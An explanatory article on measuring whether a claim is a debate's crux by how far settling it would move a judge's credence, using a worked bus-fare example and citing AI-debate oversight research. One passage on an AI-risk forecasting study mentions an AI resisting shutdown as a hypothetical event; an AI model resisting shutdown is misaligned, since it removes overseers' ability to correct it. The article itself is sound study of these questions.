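# Testing whether a claim is the crux of a debate by how far it would move the judge

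## What a crux is and why debates are tested for one

A crux is a claim that someone's conclusion depends on. If that person changed their mind about the claim, their conclusion would change or at least lose much of its support. In a debate before a judge, the conclusion that matters is the judge's verdict, so a claim is a crux if settling it would reverse the verdict or move it a long way. Testing whether a claim is a crux means finding out how much the verdict depends on it. The test is most useful when nobody can say which verdict is correct.

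### Two debaters, a judge and no answer key

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed this kind of debate in *AI safety via debate* as a way to supervise AI systems whose work is too complicated for a person to check directly. Two AI agents receive the same question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. A human judge reads the whole transcript and decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. Only one agent can win, so each has a reason to look for faults in the other's case. Irving and colleagues hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one, but they treat this as a question for experiment.

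"AI safety via debate" illustrates the game with a question about where to go on vacation. One agent, Alice, answers Alaska, and the other, Bob, answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice then points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. If she is right, Bali is impossible and Alaska wins. Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks, which would make Bali possible again. The agents don't need to bring up Bali's beaches or the mild Alaskan summer, because good play narrows the dispute to a single line of argument, in this case whether the passport can arrive in time. The judge may not have thought of the passport unprompted, and could have felt quite sure of Bali before Alice mentioned it.

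Measuring whether debate helps a judge is easiest when the right answer is already known. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, one true and one false in each pair, and had two copies of a language model defend the two statements. The share of human judges who picked the true statement rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. Controversial topics can have known answers too. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, used disputed statements about COVID-19 that experts had already checked against journal articles. Their judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% across 448 debate sessions.

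Both teams asked judges for an answer and a confidence rating before and after the debate, so they could also measure how often a debate changed a judge's mind, rightly or wrongly. Rahman and colleagues report that judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 switched their answer in 24.1% of debate sessions, and judges with sceptical views in 28.2%. These figures measure the effect of the debate as a whole, so they do not show which of the debaters' claims changed judges' minds.

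Many questions have no known correct answer. Whether a city should abolish its bus fares depends partly on forecasts that nobody can check in advance, and partly on how one weighs a gain to some people against a cost to others. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs*, ran debates on 145 such questions, drawn from collections of moral dilemmas and contentious opinion questions. They acknowledge that they could not compute the judge's accuracy, so they counted how often the judge sided with each debater and had a second model compare the quality of the arguments. Models won more often when they defended a position they already held, yet the second model rated their arguments higher when they argued against their own beliefs. The judge also tended to favour the second debater when that debater could read the first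 one's argument before replying. So a win rate can reflect things that have little to do with the content of any claim, and a rating of the arguments is a poor guide to what persuaded the judge.

Other researchers grade the conduct of the debate. For open-ended tasks, *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025) scores whether the agents' claims are factual and whether the agents drift off topic. In *Beyond Answer Sharing* (2026), a language model grades each reply from 1 to 10 on how precisely it rebuts a specific argument, whether the debater holds or changes its position because of evidence, and whether the reply adds anything new. The model is instructed to keep these grades separate from whether the answer is correct.

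These are reasonable things to want from a debate, but a debater could do well on all of them while arguing about something that makes no difference to the judge. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an organisation that teaches reasoning techniques at workshops, describes listening to somebody spend ten minutes conclusively proving a side point that could never have changed the listener's mind. That time is wasted even if the proof is flawless and the rebuttal precise.

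This is why people look for cruxes. When nobody can score the verdict, they can still check whether the debaters argued over the claims it depends on. That requires knowing only what this judge's verdict depends on, so the result is a fact about the judge. A claim can be the crux for a judge with a muddled idea of how cities pay for buses even if a transport economist would dismiss it.

### Where the word comes from

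"Crux" is an ordinary English word that shares a root with "crucial", as Sabien notes in *Double Crux*, a chapter of CFAR's handbook. Its technical use spread from double crux, a technique for two people who disagree. The *Double crux* entry on the wiki of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence, credits CFAR with having "refined and formalized" the technique. The CFAR instructor Sabien (2017) gave the standard public account in *Double crux*, an essay that appeared on the forum in January of that year.

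In the shortest definition, which Bensinger, Raemon and gjm wrote for the same wiki, a crux for a belief B is another belief C such that changing one's mind about C would also change one's mind a lot about B. Their example is the belief that it is raining, whose cruxes might include the beliefs that one is standing outside getting wet and that one is not dreaming. Hardly anybody standing in the rain would think to mention the second, and nobody nearby would dispute it, but it is still a crux because anyone who stopped believing it would also stop believing that it is raining.

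A crux in this sense, a single crux, belongs to one person, while a double crux is a statement that two people disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. Suppose one person thinks that middle-school students should wear uniforms and another thinks they should not. As a possible double crux, CFAR suggests the statement that uniforms make it harder for rich and poor students to judge one another by their clothes. It is a double crux if the first person would stop supporting uniforms on finding it false and the second would accept them on finding it true. The two then agree that schools should have uniforms if uniforms reduce these divisions over clothing, and should not if they don't. CFAR counts this as a success even before anyone has checked the facts, because the two now have a question they can investigate together instead of only opposing conclusions.

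How well this works in practice is uncertain. Sabien describes the method as resting on informal theories of social interaction, with some preliminary success but no formal study. CFAR's definition of a crux is useful for testing debates, but borrowing it does not provide a validated procedure.

Borrowing the idea for debate also changes the situation in two ways. First, double crux is cooperative, and each person tells the other where an argument would be most effective, whereas a debater who wants to win has an incentive to hide this. Sabien imagines an arguer who buries the true crux in a list of eleven supporting points, hoping the opponent will waste time on the others. Second, the judge's belief decides the debate. Debaters in an experiment often defend a position that the experimenter assigned to them, so their arguments may have nothing to do with their own beliefs. A claim can decide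 the debate whether or not either debater would change sides over it, so one looks for a single crux, the judge's.

Recent work on AI forecasting also uses the term "crux", but replaces the judge with a prediction market or repeated runs of a model. In *CruxBench*, Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026) ask language models to propose cruxes for questions about future events. They define a crux as a subquestion whose answer would help people update their beliefs about the main question, and they measure those beliefs by prices in a prediction market, where people bet on what will happen. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) cite Sabien for the term and study a model's own reasoning by running it many times on the same question. They define a crux as a subquestion that the runs answer differently and whose answer may have altered the conclusion. One of their questions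 is whether Frontier Airlines will file for bankruptcy. If every run took the same view of the airline's cash position, the cash position would not be a crux under this definition, however much the forecast depended on it. Under the wiki's definition it could well be one, just as "I'm not dreaming" is.

The definitions also differ on how much has to change. CFAR's requires the conclusion to reverse, while the wiki's requires only a large change of mind. They also differ on whether anybody must be able to check a crux. The wiki doesn't require this, and CFAR treats a concrete, checkable claim as ideal but not necessary. Dai and colleagues do require it, because they can score a crux only if it resolves. For the question of whether the United States will enter a recession, they give "Will the U.S. economy show signs of weakness?" as a bad candidate. It sounds relevant, but it is too vague for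 two people to agree on whether it has come true.

### Putting numbers on a judge's dependence

A verdict is only a yes or a no, so to say that a claim would "strongly move" a judge, we also need to know how firmly the judge holds the verdict. Philosophers call the strength of a belief a credence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates this with its author's strong belief that he is alive, his weaker confidence that his next conference talk will go well, and his strong disbelief that the talk will be about the Mongol Empire. On a scale from 0 to 1, a credence of 0 means certainty that something is false, 1 means certainty that it is true, and 0.5 means leaning neither way. If V is the proposition the judge must accept or reject, P(V) is the judge's credence in it. A simple rule is that the judge accepts V when P(V) is above 0.5.

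The other idea is conditional probability. P(V|C), read as "the probability of V given C", is the judge's credence in V supposing that the claim C is true. P(V|not C) is the judge's credence in V supposing that C is false. Neither number measures how likely C is. A judge may think C very unlikely and still know exactly what would follow if it were true.

In an invented example, a judge hears a debate on whether a city should abolish its bus fares. V is the proposition that it should. At the end, the judge's credence in V is 0.60, so the judge accepts V, though without much conviction. Four claims came up during the debate. For each one, the judge reports a credence in the claim, a credence in V supposing the claim is true, and a credence in V supposing it is false.

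| Claim | Credence in the claim | Credence in V if the claim is true | Credence in V if the claim is false |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: ridership would rise by a fifth | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| C2: the city would not cut bus service | 0.95 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| C3: fares fall mainly on the poor | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| C4: the benefits exceed the costs | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.03 |

The first row describes a judge who has no idea whether free buses would attract a fifth more riders, but whose view of abolishing fares depends a good deal on the answer. The judge's credence that abolition is a good policy is 0.80 if ridership would rise that much and 0.40 if it would not.

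The numbers in a row are not independent of one another. The judge's present credence in V already allows for both ways the claim could turn out, so it must equal the average of the two conditional credences, with each one weighted by how likely the judge thinks that outcome is. Dai and colleagues use the same rule for their market prices under its textbook name, the law of total probability:

P(V) = P(C) × P(V|C) + P(not C) × P(V|not C)

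For C1 this gives 0.50 × 0.80 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60, as it should. The reason is easier to see in whole numbers. Among 100 cities that look just like this one to the judge, ridership would rise by a fifth in 50, and abolition would be the right decision in 40 of those. Ridership would not rise that much in the other 50, and abolition would be right in 20 of those, which makes 60 cities out of 100.

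So if confirming a claim would raise the judge's credence in V above 0.60, refuting it must lower the credence below 0.60, and vice versa. The rule also explains why the second row is lopsided. The judge is already almost certain that the city would keep its bus service intact, so confirming this would raise the credence only from 0.60 to 0.625. The opposite answer would surprise the judge and change the credence much more.

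Real people's numbers need not fit together this neatly. An older version of the entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the laws of probability as constraints on rational degrees of belief, so a judge can break them. An experimenter also cannot wait to see what the judge would think in each case. In a prediction market, as Dai and colleagues note, a subquestion resolves only one way, so nobody sees the price that the other answer would have produced. In the bus-fare debate, the judge has to give a verdict before the claim is settled. The last two columns of the table are therefore the judge's answers to hypothetical questions. The basic test for a crux measures the gap between the verdict the judge would give if the claim were settled as true and the one they would give if it were settled as false.

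## Flipping the verdict, moving it, and being necessary for it

A person who calls a claim a crux may mean that settling it could reverse the verdict, that settling it could move the judge a long way, or that the verdict cannot be right unless the claim is true. A claim can easily have one of these properties without another. All three depend on the same two numbers, P(V|C) and P(V|not C), so the bus-fare judge's answers are enough to tell them apart.

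### The criteria

A claim C passes the flip test if resolving it one way would move the judge's credence in V across the threshold for accepting V. When the threshold is one half, P(V|C) and P(V|not C) must lie on opposite sides of 0.5. Because the judge's present credence is an average of these two numbers, it lies between them, and at most one answer can overturn the present verdict. If the judge accepts V, only the answer that lowers the credence could do so.

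A claim's swing is P(V|C) minus P(V|not C). The claim passes the swing test if the absolute value of its swing is at least a cutoff the experimenter has chosen, say 0.30. The test uses the absolute value because the swing is negative for a claim that counts against V. It sets no threshold on the verdict itself.

Necessity is a stricter condition. A judge considers a claim C necessary for V if they think V cannot be true when C is false, so that their P(V|not C) is 0. People rarely give anything a probability of exactly 0, so in practice one would have to count a claim as necessary if P(V|not C) is at most, say, 0.05.

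The bus-fare judge, who is at 0.60, gives these results:

| Claim | Does either answer flip the verdict? | Swing | Is the claim necessary? |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1: ridership would rise by a fifth | Yes, if false (0.40) | 0.40 | No |
| C2: the city would not cut bus service | Yes, if false (0.125) | 0.50 | No, but V is unlikely without it |
| C3: fares fall mainly on the poor | No (0.67 or 0.53) | 0.14 | No |
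| C4: the benefits exceed the costs | Yes, if false (0.03) | 0.95 | Yes, with a margin of 0.05 |

C1 flips the verdict without being necessary for it. A judge who learned that ridership would not rise by a fifth would reject abolition, but would still give it a 40% chance of being the right policy, perhaps because free buses would save money for the people who already ride them. C3 moves the judge without flipping the verdict. The judge accepts abolition whether or not fares fall mainly on the poor, giving it a 67% chance of being right if they do and 53% if they don't.

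C2 is fairly close to being necessary, since the judge's credence in abolition would be only 0.125 if bus service were cut. It is far from sufficient, because learning that service will not be cut would raise that credence only to 0.625. C4 does best by every criterion, largely because "the benefits exceed the costs" nearly restates the verdict.

When a judge accepts V, any strictly necessary claim that the judge is still unsure of also passes the flip test, because learning that the claim is false would take the judge's credence in V to 0. If V is never true without C, then P(V|C) equals P(V) divided by P(C), which is at least P(V), so the swing is more than one half. The reverse does not hold, as C1 shows.

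### Close verdicts and confident judges

The flip test depends heavily on the judge's starting credence. Suppose a second judge ends the same debate with a credence of 0.51 in abolition and has no idea whether the city's ticket machines will need replacing soon. If they will, free buses would spare the city that expense, and the judge's credence would be 0.53. If they won't, it would be 0.49. The claim about the ticket machines passes the flip test with a swing of only 0.04. Almost any claim with some bearing on fares would also pass, so the test could give this judge dozens of cruxes that aren't worth arguing about.

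A third judge ends the debate at 0.97. Among 100 cities that look just like this one to the judge, abolition would be wrong in only 3. Suppose the judge is evenly divided on a claim, so that it is false in 50 of the 100. Even if those 50 included all 3 cities where abolition would be wrong, it would be right in the other 47, so learning that the claim is false would lower the judge's credence to no less than 0.94. To lower it to one half, the judge would have to learn something that narrowed the 100 cities to a group where abolition would be wrong in at least half. That group could contain at most 6 cities. Only news that the judge considers at most 6% likely can therefore flip this verdict, and the debate may not contain any. Learning that "I'm not dreaming" is false would qualify, but that claim is unlikely to come up.

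The swing test does not entirely escape this problem. If the third judge is evenly divided on a claim, the largest possible swing is 0.06, with conditional credences of 1 and 0.94. An experimenter who requires a swing of 0.30 will find that very confident judges have no cruxes among the claims they regard as open. That may well be the right result, since so little could move them, but it also means that we cannot fairly compare the number of cruxes in a close debate with the number in a one-sided one.

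The results also change with the threshold, even if the judge's opinions about buses stay the same. One half is natural if the judge only has to say which side is more likely to be right, but a city council might want to be surer than that before it gives up its fare revenue. If it required a credence above 0.65, the first judge, at 0.60, would reject abolition. C3 would then pass the flip test, because learning that fares fall mainly on the poor would raise the judge's credence to 0.67. C2 would fail it, because both of the credences it could lead to, 0.625 and 0.125, are below 0.65.

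### How large a swing is large enough

Deliberati's *Relevance and Corelevance*, an essay from a series on probability and argument, uses the same difference to define how relevant a premise is to a conclusion. It treats the difference as the slope of a line:

P(V) = P(V|not C) + P(C) × swing

This is the law of total probability with its terms rearranged. It gives the judge's credence in V for any credence in C, provided that P(V|C) and P(V|not C) stay fixed as the credence in C changes. This is useful because arguments seldom settle a claim completely. If good evidence raised the judge's credence in C1 from 0.50 to 0.75, the credence in V would rise to 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.70.

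The line also shows the credence at which the verdict would flip, which is 0.25 for C1 and 0.75 for C2. The judge would therefore reject abolition once their confidence in the bus service had fallen from 0.95 to 0.75, even if nobody had shown that the city would cut it.

No fact about the judge determines where a small swing becomes a large one. C1 passes with a cut-off of 0.30 but fails with a cut-off of 0.45.

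Two credences can also be compared on different scales. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem* (2003) describes subtracting one probability from the other, dividing one by the other, and doing either with odds instead. Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a credence of 0.80 means odds of 4 to 1 and one of 0.40 means odds of 2 to 3. The odds of V are therefore six times as high if C1 is true as if it is false.

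Another claim might leave a different judge at 0.99 if it is true and at 0.90 if it is false. Its swing is 0.09, less than a quarter of C1's. In odds, those probabilities are 99 to 1 and 9 to 1, which differ by a factor of eleven. C1 therefore matters far more than this claim if we subtract the probabilities, but less if we take the ratio of the odds.

The difference between 0.90 and 0.99 hardly matters for a yes-or-no verdict on bus fares. It would matter a great deal if V were the proposition that a bridge is safe, because the chance that the bridge is unsafe would fall from one in ten to one in a hundred.

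The direction of a shift and the result of the flip test are the same on every scale, because a claim that raises the probability of V also raises its odds, and a credence of one half is the same as even odds. The size of a swing does depend on the scale, so an experimenter should report the swings themselves and treat any cut-off as a convention to fix before the judges answer.

### Why the two shifts must balance

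A swing is the sum of two shifts, which can be very unequal. For a claim that supports V, the upward shift is the distance from the judge's present credence to P(V|C), and the downward shift is the distance from the present credence to P(V|not C). The law of total probability ties them together, because it makes P(V) the average of P(V|C) and P(V|not C), weighted by P(C) and P(not C). Those weights add up to 1, so one can also write P(V) as P(C) × P(V) + P(not C) × P(V). Setting the two expressions equal and collecting the terms gives

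P(C) × [P(V|C) − P(V)] = P(not C) × [P(V) − P(V|not C)]

The upward shift times the probability that the claim is true equals the downward shift times the probability that it is false. For C1, which the judge thinks equally likely to be true or false, both shifts are 0.20. For C2, the upward shift is 0.025 and the downward shift is 0.475. The downward shift is 19 times the upward shift because the judge thinks C2 is 19 times as likely to be true as false.

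A claim that the judge already believes can move the judge far only if it is shown to be false. The debater who defends abolition gains almost nothing by proving that the city would keep its bus service, whereas the opponent would win by refuting it. Deliberati's example is the premise that a job candidate has a pulse. Nobody would hire a candidate without one, but having one is a poor argument for hiring anybody, because the employer already assumed it.

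Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, named this balance in his essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*. He illustrates a breach of it with the witch trials described by Friedrich Spee, a priest who heard the confessions of condemned witches and published a bitter account of their trials in 1631. In those trials, a wicked life proved the accused guilty, and so did a good life, because witches supposedly tried hard to seem virtuous.

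A judge makes the same mistake if they are at 0.60 now but say they would be at 0.80 if ridership rose by a fifth and at 0.65 if it didn't. No weighted average of 0.80 and 0.65 equals 0.60, so an experimenter can tell that at least one of the three numbers is wrong without knowing anything about buses.

The unequal shifts are also a reason to measure the whole swing, not just one side of it. Eells and Fitelson, in *Comments and Criticism* (2000), describe P(V|C) minus P(V) as the most standard measure of how far evidence supports a hypothesis. By that measure C3 supports abolition more than C2 does (0.07 against 0.025), even though losing C2 would change the verdict and losing C3 would not.

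The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayes' Theorem* say that the philosophers Joyce and Christensen defend the swing as a measure of something important about evidence. Both argue that it helps with the problem of old evidence, which is that a fact you already know cannot raise your credence in a conclusion any further, however good a reason it is for that conclusion. The notes also warn that the swing does not measure how much support someone would gain by learning the claim is true. C2 has a larger swing than C1, yet confirming C1 would take the judge to 0.80 and confirming C2 only to 0.625.

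### The exchange under "Contra double crux"

CFAR defines a crux as a claim you can't give up without also giving up the conclusion, which can sound like the definition of a necessary condition. Gregory Lewis (2017) attacked the definition on those grounds in *Contra double crux*, which he published on LessWrong as Thrasymachus. He argues that double cruxes are rare on topics where reasonable people disagree.

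He thinks most considerations are weights on a balance. Whether he believes in God depends on many arguments, including the argument that the suffering in the world is evidence against a good creator. If he became convinced that this argument failed, he would expect to remain fairly sceptical, and a believer who came to accept it might still believe for other reasons. He grants that losing his most important consideration would sometimes push his credence across 0.5, but he doesn't think crossing this line matters much, because the gap between 0.51 and certainty is usually more important than the gap between 0.49 and 0.51.

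Dan, a member of CFAR, replied in the comments that being a crux is a matter of degree. Going from 90% sure to 60% sure is a smaller change of mind than going from 90% to 10%, but a larger one than going from 90% to 85%. He added that a typical belief has many cruxes. In his example, Ron wants to raise the UK's top tax rate by five percentage points. Ron thinks that the country has too much inequality, that a small increase would do the economy little harm, and that extra government spending does some good. Dan supposes that Ron would drop the proposal if he changed his mind about any one of these.

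Lewis answered that this would make each of the three necessary, which he found implausible because Ron could decide that inequality is no great problem and still favour the tax for other reasons. As a check, Lewis proposed that if a belief has several cruxes and each is necessary, nobody should be more confident of the belief than of the crux they are least sure of. This follows because if V cannot be true without C, then C is true in every case where V is true, so C must be at least as probable as V.

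When a verdict depends on several necessary claims, the limit on its probability is usually lower than with one. If three independent claims are all necessary and each has a probability of 0.80, the verdict's probability is at most 0.80 × 0.80 × 0.80, or about 0.51. This limit doesn't apply to claims that only add weight, because several doubtful arguments can together make a conclusion more probable than any of them.

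Dan said that CFAR could not collect the data at the time, and that he wasn't sure he disagreed with the prediction. Lewis later said he expected at least a quarter of cases to break the rule, even among people practised at finding cruxes, and offered to bet on this at five to one in the other side's favour.

We can run his test on the bus-fare judge without new data. The judge's credence is 0.60 in abolition and 0.50 in C1, so C1 breaks the rule and cannot be necessary. But C1 still flips the verdict and has a swing of 0.40, so failing the test does not show that the verdict is independent of C1.

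The explanation is that Lewis starts from a definition on which someone who stopped believing C would stop believing V, but treats it as if C being false implied that V is false. A judge who accepts whatever is more likely than not can stop accepting V when their probability for it drops to 0.5, without accepting that V is false.

If a claim's falsity would flip an accepted verdict, the upper limit on P(V) is therefore looser. P(V|C) is at most 1 and P(V|not C) is at most 0.5, so P(V) cannot exceed P(C) + 0.5 × P(not C), which is halfway between P(C) and 1. For C1 this limit is 0.75, and the judge's P(V) of 0.60 is well below it.

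Lewis illustrates his rule with somebody who is 0.9 sure that raising taxes is bad, is 0.6 sure that it would cause a recession, and regards the recession as a crux. This person breaks the looser limit too, since it is 0.8, halfway between 0.6 and 1. If they learned that there would be no recession, they would still have to be at least 0.75 sure that raising taxes is bad, so the recession is not a crux by the flip test either.

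Passing Lewis's test, on the other hand, proves very little. C2 passes easily, at 0.95 against 0.60, but isn't strictly necessary. Any irrelevant claim that the judge is sure of, such as that the city's buses are blue, would also pass.

If Lewis won his bet, he would show that people who talk about cruxes often mean something weaker than necessary conditions. Dan more or less accepts this already. He compares "crux" to "belief", which also suggests a sharp boundary where there are only degrees, and he thinks the simplification makes the idea easier to learn. Lewis replies that "strong consideration" would do just as well. He also worries that the search for cruxes encourages people to base a conclusion on one claim when they ought to weigh many.

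CFAR's instructors disagreed about how many cruxes to expect. Sabien thought there was surprisingly often just one, because most people have not carefully weighed a variety of evidence, while Dan expected several. As Lewis pointed out, the answer affects what to do, since someone who expects one crux can stop looking after finding it. An experimenter testing a debate has no good reason to assume either answer and should measure every claim that might matter.

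Lewis and Dan disagree less about what to discuss than their dispute suggests. Lewis's model is good philosophers, who start with the considerations to which their credence is most sensitive, allowing for how firmly each side holds its view and how far they disagree. Dan thinks looking for these considerations is a decent approximation to looking for cruxes. The swing measures that sensitivity, and a claim can have a large swing without being necessary for the verdict. Some judges will have no single crux, only a dozen claims with small swings, and by Lewis's account they are probably the ones who have thought hardest about the question.

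## What it means to suppose that a claim is settled

So far the bus-fare judge has answered questions of the form "what would you think if the claim were true?" An experimenter who asks this about C1 could want the judge to do any of four things: imagine learning that ridership would rise by a fifth, imagine that it would rise by a fifth while everything else about the city stayed the same, accept a referee's ruling that it would rise, or judge the debate with the passage about ridership cut out. People might describe any of these as supposing that C1 is settled, but the same judge can sensibly give a different credence for each.

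### Learning that the claim is true

The usual starting point is a remark by the philosopher Frank Ramsey, which *Against the Ramsey test* (Morton 2004) dates to 1929. In the passage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Logic of Conditionals*, two people are arguing about "If p, then q?" and are both unsure of p. Ramsey describes them as "adding p hypothetically to their stock of knowledge" and arguing about q on that basis, and so fixing how strongly they believe q given p. Philosophers call this the Ramsey test. To apply it, the judge adds C1 to everything they already believe, adjusts their other beliefs to fit, and sees how confident they then are that the city should abolish fares.

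Ramsey added two limits. First, if p turns out to be false, the degrees of belief that depended on it are void. The encyclopedia compares this to a bet that a card is a king if it is a club, which is called off if the card is a heart. A judge who answers "0.80 if ridership would rise" has therefore made no mistake if it turns out that ridership would not rise. Second, Ramsey thought that for someone certain that p is false, the question can only be about what follows from some law or hypothesis. Similarly, P(V|C) has no value when the judge gives C a probability of 0, because it is the probability that V and C are both true divided by the probability of C.

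Adding a claim to your beliefs usually changes other beliefs as well. Suppose nobody in the debate mentioned how often the city's buses run, and the judge thinks they are as likely to be frequent as infrequent. On learning that free buses would attract a fifth more riders, the judge will suspect that the buses are frequent, because few people would switch to a bus that comes once an hour even if it cost nothing. Frequent buses also count in favour of abolishing fares, since a city with a poor service might do better to spend the money on more buses. The judge might sort 100 cities that look just like this one as follows:

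| | Buses are frequent | Buses are infrequent |
|---|---|---|
| Ridership would rise by a fifth | 40 cities, credence in V 0.88 | 10 cities, credence in V 0.48 |
| Ridership would not rise that much | 10 cities, credence in V 0.72 | 40 cities, credence in V 0.32 |

These figures match the judge's earlier answers. In the top row, 40 cities at 0.88 and 10 at 0.48 average 0.80, and the bottom row averages 0.40. A judge who learns that C1 is true discards the bottom row. Four in five of the remaining cities have frequent buses, compared with half of the original 100, which accounts for part of the rise in the judge's credence.

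### Supposing that it had been true

In *Four Approaches to Supposition*, Eva, Shear and Fitelson (2022) distinguish indicative from subjunctive supposition. When you suppose something indicatively, you consider what you would expect on learning that it is true. When you suppose it subjunctively, you consider how things would be if it were true, whether or not anybody knew. They adapt two examples from the philosopher Ernest Adams. If you suppose indicatively that Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, you conclude that someone else did, because learning that Oswald was innocent would not make you doubt that Kennedy died of a gunshot. If you suppose subjunctively that Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, you conclude that Kennedy would have left Dallas unharmed, because you imagine that a "local miracle" made the supposition true without changing the past. According to Morton, later writers have applied Ramsey's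 idea only to indicative conditionals.

Eva and colleagues model subjunctive supposition with a rule called imaging, which the philosopher David Lewis proposed in 1976. The judge moves the probability of each possibility in which the claim is false to the most similar possibility in which it is true, instead of discarding the false ones. All 100 cities stay in the count. In the 50 where ridership would not have risen, the judge supposes that it would, but leaves the timetables unchanged. Half of the 100 cities still have frequent buses, so the judge's credence in V is halfway between 0.88 and 0.48, which is 0.68. If the judge supposes in the same way that C1 is false, the credence is halfway between 0.72 and 0.32, which is 0.52.

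C1 therefore passes the flip test if the judge imagines learning the answer, because 0.40 is below one half, but it fails if the judge holds the bus service fixed, because 0.52 is above one half. Holding the bus service fixed also reduces the swing from 0.40 to 0.16. The difference of 0.24 is due to what the judge would infer from C1 about the buses.

The difference can be much larger. *A causal theory of suppositional reasoning* (Gebharter, Feldbacher-Escamilla and Sikorski, 2026) gives the example of Alice, an office worker who thinks there is a 0.5% chance of a fire in her building. Fires nearly always set off the alarm, but many other things can set it off too. If Alice learns that the alarm is ringing, her credence in a fire rises to 3.2%. If she supposes that something set off the alarm independently of any fire, it stays at 0.5%. Her credence that everyone will leave the building is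 98% either way, because people respond to the alarm whatever caused it.

The law of total probability holds for the learning question, but not always for the subjunctive one. Suppose the judge thought abolition was right in exactly the cities where the buses are frequent and ridership would rise. There are 40 such cities out of 100, so the judge's credence in V would be 0.40. With the bus service held fixed, the judge would answer 0.50 if ridership would rise and 0 if it wouldn't, and these average 0.25, not 0.40. An experimenter who used the law to check such answers would wrongly conclude that the judge was inconsistent.

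Grammar is an unreliable way to tell a judge which question to answer. Gebharter and colleagues discuss a sentence about a king who would have been in his castle if the flag had been flying. The verb is subjunctive, but flying a flag does not cause a king to be home, so the flag seems to serve as evidence that he is there. The subjunctive can also suggest that a claim is false. Skovgaard-Olsen and Collins, in *Indicatives, Subjunctives, and the Falsity of the Antecedent*, give an example that begins "If the authors had been linguists", which would be odd to say of people who might well be linguists. An experimenter should instead tell the judge outright whether to hold other things fixed.

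Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues met this ambiguity in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study for the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). They brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. They asked for each person's probability of catastrophe "conditional on" various events happening by 2030. Participants could isolate the effect of the event, or they could consider everything they would learn about the world from its happening. Judging by their written reasons, most did the latter.

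A participant could give a higher probability of catastrophe if new AI regulation passes without thinking that the regulation would do any harm. The regulation might make a catastrophe less likely, but its passage might also be a sign that AI had become alarming enough to force governments to act. Two people can also imagine different events when they read the same question. When asked whether an AI will resist being shut down, somebody who fears AI may picture a system defying powerful governments, while a sceptic may picture an incident that only technically counts.

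Some forecasters now distinguish the two questions. Molly (2025), in *Conditional Forecasting as Model Parameterization*, asks what you would think "if I knew" that a claim was true, which is the learning question. FutureSearch's *Forecast Conditional Scenarios*, the documentation for a forecasting tool, recommends a separate function when the condition is something the user controls, such as how much to fund a project.

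The learning question is the better default for testing cruxes. The experimenter wants to know what verdict the judge would reach after getting an answer about ridership, and the judge will also draw conclusions about the buses from that answer. The subjunctive question is useful afterwards for finding out how much of the shift in the verdict is due to the claim itself.

### Rulings and deletions

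A referee might tell the judge to accept that ridership would rise by a fifth. If the judge takes the ruling as a finding of fact and trusts the referee completely, this is the same as learning C1, and the judge moves to 0.80. If the judge thinks there is a 10% chance that the referee is wrong, they should move to 0.90 × 0.80 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.76. A judge who takes the ruling as a rule of the exercise, which says nothing about the real city, has no reason to revise their opinion of the bus service and may answer 0.68. The ruling therefore has no fixed meaning until the experimenter explains where it comes from and what the judge may infer from it.

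Deleting a passage is different from supposing that the claim it discusses is false, because deletion only returns the judge to the credence they would have had without reading it. If the debaters' exchange about ridership raised the judge's credence in C1 from 0.35 to 0.50, a judge who never read it would still be at 0.35, and their credence in V would be 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.54.

| What the experimenter asks of the judge | Credence in V if C1 is true | Credence in V if C1 is false |
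|---|---|---|
| Learn the answer | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| Suppose the answer and hold the bus service fixed | 0.68 | 0.52 |
| Accept a ruling that is 90% likely to be right | 0.76 | 0.44 |
| Judge the debate without the passage on C1 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The last row has the same number twice because the result of deleting the passage doesn't depend on how the claim turns out. The passage moved the judge by 0.06, from 0.54 to 0.60. If the two debaters had argued equally well and left the judge's credence in C1 where it began, the passage would not have moved the judge, even though settling the claim would still change the verdict.

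The reverse can happen too. A passage about ridership might contain a touching story about a pensioner who can't afford to visit her sister. Deleting the passage removes the story, which might make the judge less keen on free buses, whatever they think about ridership. Deletion therefore measures all of the passage's effects on the judge, including those unrelated to the claim. This is a reasonable way to study persuasion, but the wrong way to find out what would happen if somebody answered the question.

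### When a debate only partly settles a claim

The calculation for the referee with a 90% chance of being right is an instance of Jeffrey's rule, named after the philosopher Richard Jeffrey. It applies when something changes a person's credence in a claim without making them certain. If q is the judge's new credence in C, the new credence in V is

P′(V) = q × P(V|C) + (1 − q) × P(V|not C)

Suppose a good argument later in the debate raises the judge's credence in C1 from 0.50 to 0.80. Then P′(V) is 0.80 × 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.64 + 0.08 = 0.72, so the judge's credence in the verdict has risen by 0.12, from 0.60 to 0.72. If q is 1, the rule gives P(V|C), so learning a claim for certain is a special case.

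The rule is another form of Deliberati's straight line, so it also assumes that P(V|C) and P(V|not C) stay fixed. Philosophers call this assumption rigidity. It is reasonable if the argument bears on abolition only through ridership, as an expert's forecast of ridership might if it came without reasons.

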